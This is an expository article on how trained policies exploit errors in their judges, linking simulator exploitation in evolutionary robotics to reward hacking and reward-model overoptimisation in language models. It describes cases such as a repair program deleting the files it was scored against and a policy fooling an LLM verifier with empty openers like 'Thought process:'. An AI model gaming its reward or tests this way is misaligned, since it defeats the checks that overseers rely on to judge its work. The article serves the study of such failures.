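# Policies that exploit flaws in the models judging them: lessons from evolutionary robotics for joint training

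## Policies, judges and the reality gap

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. The program that sets a small robot's wheel speeds from its sensor readings is a policy, and so is a language model that turns a question into an answer. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good policy by hand, so engineers train one by trial and error. The policy produces some behaviour, a judge scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the scores. The judge may be a physics simulator, a neural network fitted to human opinions or a program that checks answers. It stands in for the ground truth, which is the outcome people care about, such as how far a real robot walks or whether an answer is correct.

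Judges contain errors, and training favours whatever scores well. An exploit is behaviour that scores well because of an error in the judge, not because it is good. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robot navigation. When a simulator lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, agents can exploit the sliding, and their simulated scores then predict their performance on hardware poorly. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by a computerised form of natural selection, have struggled with exploits since the 1990s. People who train language models, or train robots inside learned simulators, now face much the same problem.

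### Two ways of improving a policy

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidate policies. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran one on a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across with eight infra-red proximity sensors. Each of their 80 candidates was a list of numbers fixing the connection strengths in a small neural network between the sensors and the wheels. The robot drove under each candidate in turn for 80 movements of 300 milliseconds, while a computer worked out its fitness, a single number for how well it had done:

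$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

Here $V$ measures the speed of the wheels, $\Delta v$ the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and $i$ the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate therefore scored well by driving fast and straight while keeping clear of the walls. Fitter candidates were more likely to leave copies in the next generation, with random changes to some of the numbers and occasional mixing between two parents. In the first generations, most candidates spun on the spot. By about the fiftieth, the best drove smooth laps of a narrow corridor without touching the walls.

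Reinforcement learning usually improves one policy instead of a population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random, and over many attempts the algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is usually the whole response, and the reward is a single score from the judge. Training also starts from a model that can already write, rather than from random actions.

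The two methods change the policy in different ways, but both rely on the judge's score for information about the goal. If that score is wrong for some behaviours, neither method can detect the error.

### Why use a judge at all

Floreano and Mondada scored every candidate on the real robot, so they needed no simulator, but this was slow. Testing 80 candidates for 24 seconds each, with five seconds of random driving between tests to keep them separate, took about 39 minutes a generation. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, calculated that evolving collision-free navigation over the full hundred generations took 65 hours. He found it hard to see how the approach could scale to behaviours that need thousands or millions of generations. At the same pace, ten thousand generations would take about nine months, and a million would take 74 years.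 Jakobi also pointed out that somebody has to automate the robot's return to its starting place, keep it powered, and repair it when constant battering breaks it.

A simulator removes most of this. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the same type of robot on a workstation, starting from a random population of 64. A run consisted of a thousand fitness evaluations, each made of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. This adds up to about eleven hours of simulated driving, but each obstacle-avoidance run took about 40 minutes to compute. Today's simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026).

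Human feedback is a similar bottleneck. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward, since reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips that each lasted a second or two. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the comparisons and used its predictions to score the policy, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. This is risky because the policy learns almost entirely from predicted human judgments.

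### Four kinds of judge

A physics simulator computes how a robot and the objects around it move, step by step, from equations for mass, friction and contact. A separate fitness function scores the simulated motion, and the two together make up the judge. The equations always simplify reality. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real robot links bend under load, while the simulator treats them as rigid, and that real batteries drop in voltage just when the motors need it.

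A world model is a neural network that does the job of a simulator. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a predictive system that estimates how the relevant parts of the world will change, in particular when a robot acts on them. Some world models predict video frames, and others predict a compressed internal state. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how engineers use them both to train policies and to rank candidate behaviours before the robot tries any of them. Like a physics simulator, a world model needs an added source of reward before it can act as a judge. Engineers can change the friction in a physics simulator, so they can train a policy in many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, a method called domain randomisation. Wong and colleagues point out that world models, which learn from finite data, do not generally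 offer that degree of control. This difference will matter for the remedies.

A reward model predicts how much people would like a response. Its training data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

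$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the network ranks it correctly by two points, and 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly by two points. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the loss. The network will also score responses unlike any in the comparisons, but no human choices constrain those scores.

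A verifier decides whether an answer is correct or meets a stated requirement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test it against a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by putting a program through tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response. In a common form of training, the policy generates several responses to one question, the verifier scores each 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a right answer is a false negative. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

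### The reality gap, and what counts as transfer

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance under the simulator and its performance in the real world. Wong and colleagues write it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\psi$ a measure of success at the task. Usage varies. Aljalbout and colleagues keep "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and call the difference in results the "performance gap". The distinction is a useful one, because an inaccurate simulator need not produce a large $G$. Jakobi remarks that there is little point in modelling the colour of objects for a robot that carries only sonar. Conversely, a policy that has come to depend on one small inaccuracy may lose everything on the real robot.

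"Reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" overlap but are not identical, although *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats them as two names for one failure. A camera-guided robot that fails because real lighting differs from simulated lighting shows a reality gap, but it has not exploited the simulator if its behaviour gained nothing from that difference during training. The clearest sign of exploitation is that the judge's score keeps rising during training while true quality falls, a stage known as overoptimisation in work on reward models.

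Researchers have defined successful transfer from simulation to reality in different ways. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey counted a transfer as successful if the robot behaved as its simulated counterpart had. They scored this correspondence by eye, out of ten, and scored the quality of the behaviour separately. One light-seeking controller received 10 for correspondence and 5 for quality because the real robot faithfully reproduced a mediocre performance. Two years later, Jakobi dropped the comparison with simulation and wrote that a controller had crossed the gap if on the real robot it "successfully and reliably displays the behavior it was evolved to display". Under this definition, a controller could succeed even if the real robot moved quite differently from the simulated one.

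From here on, transfer means, in Jakobi's later sense, that a policy trained against a judge succeeds when measured against ground truth. Under the earlier meaning, a robot that sits still in both simulation and the laboratory is a perfect match, and its gap $G$ is also zero. Jakobi conceded that his later criterion may be somewhat subjective, since someone has to decide whether a robot reliably does its task. A pass also doesn't show how much performance the policy lost between the judge and ground truth, so the size of the gap is still worth knowing where it has been measured.

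With language models, ground truth is often measured only approximately. To check whether verifiers were being fooled during training, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) generated responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the verifier's rewards with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model used as the reference. Experiments on reward models often use a larger "gold" reward model as the reference, in place of human opinion.

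### What updates the judge

A frozen judge stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The 1995 Khepera simulator was a frozen judge. The researchers fitted its equations to measurements from the robot, then left it unchanged while the controllers evolved. World4RL, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, improves robot policies inside a frozen world model. The early standard recipe for language models, as Lambert sets it out, also uses a frozen judge. People supply comparisons, a reward model learns from them, and the language model then trains against the finished reward model. Because a frozen judge doesn't change, the policy can exploit any error in it throughout training.

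In joint training, the judge changes while the policy learns, either at every step or in rounds. The source of the judge's new information is then the key issue.

Fresh ground truth can correct a judge as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. Because the clips kept coming from the changing policy, people could spot new exploits and mark them down. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes a counterpart for learned simulators, a two-player game. One player looks for the policy whose predicted value differs most from its real-world value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. Both methods need a continuing supply of real tests or human labels, which judges are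 meant to make unnecessary.

Alternatively, the judge learns only from the policy or from itself. Gupta and Joshi describe rewards that come from the policy's own majority vote, which needs no answer key. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and the algorithm rewards the responses that agree with it. But if the policy usually gets a question wrong, the vote rewards the mistake, and the next vote will probably be more lopsided. Agreement between policy and judge can then grow while accuracy falls, and nothing inside the loop detects the fall. Updating the judge on its own verdicts at every step teaches it nothing about the ground truth, but even a few real test results each month would.

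### The correspondence between robots and language models

A comparison between evolutionary robotics and current training methods rests on matching up the parts:

| | Evolutionary robotics | Reward model | Verifier | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Robot controller | Language model | Language model | Robot controller |
| Judge | Simulator with a fitness function | Network that predicts human preference | Answer checker, test suite or judging model | Learned predictor with a source of reward |
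| Ground truth | What the real robot does | True quality of the response | Whether the answer is correct | What the real robot does |

The comparison with evolutionary robotics is close for world models, since in both cases the policy eventually runs on a real robot. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) extends the robotics vocabulary to agents built on large pretrained models, and divides the gap into differences in what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the world responds and how success is rewarded. A reward model that scores single responses involves only the difference in reward. It doesn't simulate physics, so it is more like the fitness function than the simulator.

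The ground truth also differs. A Khepera robot either hits the wall or does not, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree about a response, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for similar unreliability in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The correspondence is therefore a working assumption, and evidence from language models is needed to show how far it holds.

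## How optimisation finds a judge's errors

A judge does not have to favour bad policies for training to go wrong. Suppose it scores several candidates, and write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$S_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $V_i$ is the candidate's true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is the judge's error. Suppose also that the errors average zero whatever the true values are. The candidate with the highest score will still, on average, be worse than its score suggests.

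To see why, call the winner $w$ and the truly best candidate $b$. The winner's score is at least as high as $b$'s, because it is the highest of all. On average $b$'s score equals its true value, because the errors average zero. And $b$'s true value is at least as high as the winner's, because $b$ is the best. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_b] = \mathbb{E}[V_b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_w]$$

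so the winner's average error, $\mathbb{E}[S_w - V_w]$, cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the errors have some chance of changing who wins.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where a firm might rank projects by estimated value and pick the top one. In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, and Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options.

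Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates it.

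Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang held back another 600 questions as a check. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the held-back questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The judge tested the right task but used too few questions, so scores were inflated even though it had no particular weakness to exploit.

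Hu and Tang also show that the curse can arise with a single candidate if acceptance depends on its score. If a rewrite is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the test, and the loop keeps it only when it appears better, then a kept rewrite looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Such cases were common, because after the first generation only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

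### The same bias in a simulator

Robotics has its own version, the simulation optimisation bias, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted from earlier work on optimisation. It arises when an engineer uses domain randomisation with $n$ simulators, whose parameters are $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, and trains a policy with settings $\theta$ on their average:

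$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

Here $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the return, or total reward, that the policy can expect in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the score training reaches on the simulators it drew, averaged over many draws. The second is the best average score any single policy could achieve over all the simulators the engineer might have drawn. The inequality holds because a policy tuned to particular simulators does at least as well in them as any policy chosen without seeing them. Muratore and colleagues call the bias "always positive", but under the formula it can also be zero, for instance if one policy is best in every simulator.

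Their illustration is a passenger in a catapult who has landed on either Mars or Venus and adjusts the spring to fly as low as possible. In a simplified version, the two planets are equally likely and the height of the flight is $(\theta - x)^2$, where $\theta$ is the spring setting and $x$ is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus. The best setting for someone who doesn't know the planet is 0.5, which gives a height of 0.25 on both. Someone who has practised once, on Mars, chooses 0 and expects a height of 0. That setting gives an average height of 0.5 over the two planets, twice as high as necessary. In this version, the bias is $0.25/n$ after $n$ practice landings.

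Muratore and colleagues prove more generally that the expected bias does not grow as $n$ increases. The proof assumes that the real robot's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Drawing more simulators can therefore reduce the bias caused by a small sample, but it cannot correct for a physical effect that all of them leave out, such as links that bend under load.

### How a rare flaw takes over

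Random error tends to make the highest-scoring candidate worse than its score suggests, but it need not make further search harmful. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a candidate's true value is, on average, half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3, and searching through more candidates raises both averages.

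Now give the judge one rare flaw. One candidate in 1,000 has some worthless feature that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its true value. The chance that a search through $n$ candidates meets the flaw at least once is $1 - 0.999^n$, and a flawed candidate almost always wins, because ordinary scores rarely get much above 5. The averages for the winner are as follows:

| Candidates searched | Chance of meeting the flaw | Judged score | True value | True value if the judge had no flaw |
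|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The judged score rises throughout the table, while true value peaks early and then falls to a low of about 0.6 at around 3,000 candidates. True value recovers slightly by 10,000 because about ten candidates now carry the bonus, and the judge's choice among them depends partly on their true value. Even so, a search through 10,000 candidates does no better than a search through ten.

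An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this flaw, which lowers the correlation between score and true value over random candidates only from 0.71 to 0.69. A test on 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of including none that the flaw affects. Training scores many more candidates and selects them less randomly.

Algorithms that improve a policy step by step can also make an exploit more common after finding it, even if nobody intends this and the policy does not model the judge. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses an exploit that always earns a reward, while honest responses earn one 40% of the time. If each round of training copies responses in proportion to their reward, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of 2.5 per round. The exploit makes up 60% of responses after eight rounds and about 90% after ten.

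### Exploits from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their users. The accounts are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so they show what can happen but not how often.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches the aircraft's hook. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

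In a second case, a simulator of soft robots made of small cells saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

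GenProg, which repairs faulty software, is an early example of optimisation against a verifier. It evolves changes to the code and scores them by how many tests the resulting program passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate damaged the judge by deleting those files, after which the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others in the population.

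Repairing the judge after each exploit was discovered often worked in these accounts, but not always. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own energy model as the judge. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Exploits in robotics can be less absurd and harder to notice. One four-legged robot walked 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 in reality. Some evolved controllers have exploited the random noise in their simulator.

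### Short replies that fool language-model judges

The clearest modern counterpart comes from a failed training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A policy was being trained to answer questions, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. Given the question and a reference answer, the verifier judged whether the policy's response matched the reference. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the verifier kept marking as correct.

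The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten such replies, using questions from five collections. The replies were openers, single punctuation marks and a blank space. None of them answered the question, so every acceptance was a false positive. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67% of the time on average, and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 81%. GPT-4o averaged 15%, but on school arithmetic it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer 54% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 12%, but accepted a blank space for 58% of the questions in a harder mathematics set. Newer models have since superseded all of these judges, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

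Conventional tests would not have exposed the problem. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 0.80, yet it accepted just 13% of the worthless replies. An engineer choosing between the two Qwen models by accuracy would have picked the 72B model, which is far easier to fool. This real judge has the same kind of rare flaw as the one in the worked example. Ordinary responses almost never consist of one word, so a sample of them does not test how the judge handles such a reply.

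Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to false positives, which rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts sometimes increased false positives, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on school arithmetic from 13% to 88%. Hiding the question from the judge, so that it could only compare the response with the reference answer, cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate on the same problems from 88% to zero, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions.

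Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing examples. The average false positive rate on the ten replies fell to 0.1% for one judge and 0.8% for the other, although the added fragments included none of the ten. The result is encouraging, but it covers only those ten replies, and a policy in training keeps searching for others. Zhao and colleagues found that new replies that fool a judge are easy to find. For example, "mental process", which is close in meaning to "Thought process:", fooled GPT-4o on 16% of the arithmetic questions. Reward models that give numerical scores have similar weaknesses, and one began to give higher scores to replies that opened with "Okay".

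### Why errors grow as the policy moves

A judge's accuracy always refers to some collection of behaviours, usually the ones in its training data or test data. Training then changes which behaviours occur. If $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start and $\pi$ the policy after training, the judge's average error on the new policy's responses $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\varepsilon(y)\right]$$

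provided the new policy produces nothing that the old one could never have produced. The ratio is large for the behaviours that training has made more common, and those are the behaviours the judge scores highly, with or without good reason. In the worked example, the bonus adds just 0.01 to the average error over random candidates. Among winners of a search through 1,000, the share of flawed candidates rises from 0.1% to 63%, and the bonus adds 6.3.

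So the average error can grow even if the judge's assessment of every behaviour stays the same. It can also grow because judges tend to be less accurate where they have little data. A straight line fitted to data points is a simple example. The uncertainty of its prediction $k$ standard deviations from the centre of the data is $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ times the uncertainty at the centre, so ten standard deviations out it is about ten times as large, even if the true relationship is a straight line.

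If the true relationship is nonlinear, the error becomes systematic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy that trains against it will then write longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

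*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme mathematical example in which a predictive model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, its data come from randomised treatment, and the analyst checks it on separate data. The recommended treatment still has no real benefit, because optimisation selects it from a region with hardly any data. The example is deliberately artificial, but it shows that these checks, even together, cannot guarantee that an optimised choice will perform as predicted.

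### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against a reward model. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against these smaller models.

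They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the judge picks one, as in the worked example. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every response the same probability as the old one and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

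$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, where the $\alpha$s and $\beta$s are constants that depend on the judge. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the judge's own score keeps climbing. Setting the slope to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. On the best-of-$n$ curve, a policy that moves twice as far as the peak has lost everything it had gained. On the reinforcement learning curve this happens at about 2.7 times the distance.

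Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, but the best-of-$n$ formula, which they settled on using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models smoothly and predictably produced higher peaks and slower declines. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, so in this limited test the larger policy did not exploit the judge more.

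They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random error, the kind behind the optimiser's curse, would reduce $\alpha$, the initial rate of improvement, but could not by itself make true quality fall. They expect the fall, and hence $\beta$, to come mostly from the policy leaving the judge's training data. This explanation is plausible and matches the worked example, where quality declines only after the flaw is added. But the experiments don't establish it, because they did not measure the judge's errors at different distances from its training data.

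Later work has mostly supported the hump-shaped curve, with less support for the exact formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They found the same rise and fall, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

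Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-$n$, the true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. This leaves four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. In the worked example, the true value rises, falls and rises again, so their theorem cannot hold as generally as they state it. Their analysis still shows that the true reward need not fall, and that an imperfect judge can remain useful however hard a policy optimises against it.

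Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a hole in the original results. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They also derived a matching upper limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards are normally distributed:

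$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. The policy's distance from its starting point should therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data.

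Adding comparisons is an inefficient way to protect against exploits. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by 40%, and doubling the peak would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The data do not fully settle the formula, since for the smallest judge $\log M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better when the labels contained noise. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, which would be far faster, fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

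All these experiments used frozen judges, but Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for joint training in which fresh labels update the reward model. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold reward should be higher by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances can be added together. Under their interpretation of the constants, retraining would recover some of what the policy loses by moving outside the judge's training data, but not the loss from random error.

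## Adding noise and randomising the simulator

An engineer who cannot remove an error from a simulator may still be able to stop policies from exploiting it by making the error vary unpredictably from one test to the next. A policy that depends on the error will then score well in some tests and badly in others. Jakobi built a method on this idea in 1997. The method grew out of an earlier experiment, in which he and two colleagues found that plain random noise helped most when its level matched the real robot's.

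### Three levels of noise

In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for the Khepera robot on two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. The researchers measured how much the real sensors and motors fluctuated, then ran evolution with no noise in the simulator, with noise of the measured size, and with twice that much.

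Each combination of task and noise level had five runs, which makes 30 in all. The average marks out of ten, for how closely the real robot matched the simulated one and for the quality of the simulated behaviour, were:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: match | Obstacle avoidance: quality | Light seeking: match | Light seeking: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
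| As measured | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Measured noise gave the best match in both tasks. The evidence is not strong, because there were only five runs per level and the ranges overlap. In obstacle avoidance, the marks for matching ran from 7 to 9 with measured noise and from 4 to 8 with no noise. The people who built the simulator also gave the marks. But the mismatches were mostly in the expected direction. Controllers from the noiseless simulator tended to behave more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and those from the noisiest simulator less erratically.

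Noise also affected how good the evolved behaviour was. Without it, evolution tended to produce strategies that did extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. Each fitness score came from only two trials, so such a strategy could score highly if it was lucky with both starting positions. With double noise, luck again decided much of the score. Jakobi and colleagues think it a coincidence that the same noise level was best on both measures.

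One obstacle avoider exploited the noiseless simulator by always turning through exactly ninety degrees. Without noise, it reacted identically every time it met the same situation, so it circled the room indefinitely and scored well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it never settled into the circuit. Because its neural network was blind on one side, it eventually hit things.

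Too much noise also produced an exploit. One light seeker used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reached both sensors too weakly to drive both wheels at once. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally raised both readings together and the robot moved forward, making its light seeking close to optimal. On the real robot, which was less noisy, it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 7 for quality and 2 for matching reality.

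Getting the amount of noise right may not be enough, because the noise in real sensors can be correlated. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart and recorded them for a minute. With a bulb two feet away, their fluctuations were 85% correlated, whereas simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden then evolved light-following controllers for a Khepera robot, ten times with independent noise and ten times with partly shared noise. Immediately after transfer to the real robot, performance dropped sharply in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. After some further evolution on the real robot, the controllers that had started with partly shared noise reached a fitness of 0.795, against 0.763 for the others. At a higher overall noise level, the two groups did about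 equally well.

### Making errors unreliable

Jakobi's 1997 method starts from the observation that a simulator has to be accurate only about the features a controller uses. The engineer first chooses a base set, a list of real interactions between the robot and its surroundings (such as how the wheels respond to motor commands) that is sufficient for the task. The simulator models these interactions, if only roughly. To run at all, it must also contain features with no basis in reality, which Jakobi calls implementation aspects. For example, the engineer may know only that a sensor facing a certain way returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator must still return a particular value, and if it always returns 7, controllers can come to depend on that value.

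According to Jakobi, a controller will transfer if it is both base set exclusive, meaning that it depends on nothing outside the base set, and base set robust, meaning that it still works when the simulator's model of the base set is somewhat wrong. These conditions come close to guaranteeing transfer by definition. More boldly, he hypothesises that random variation can force evolution to satisfy them.

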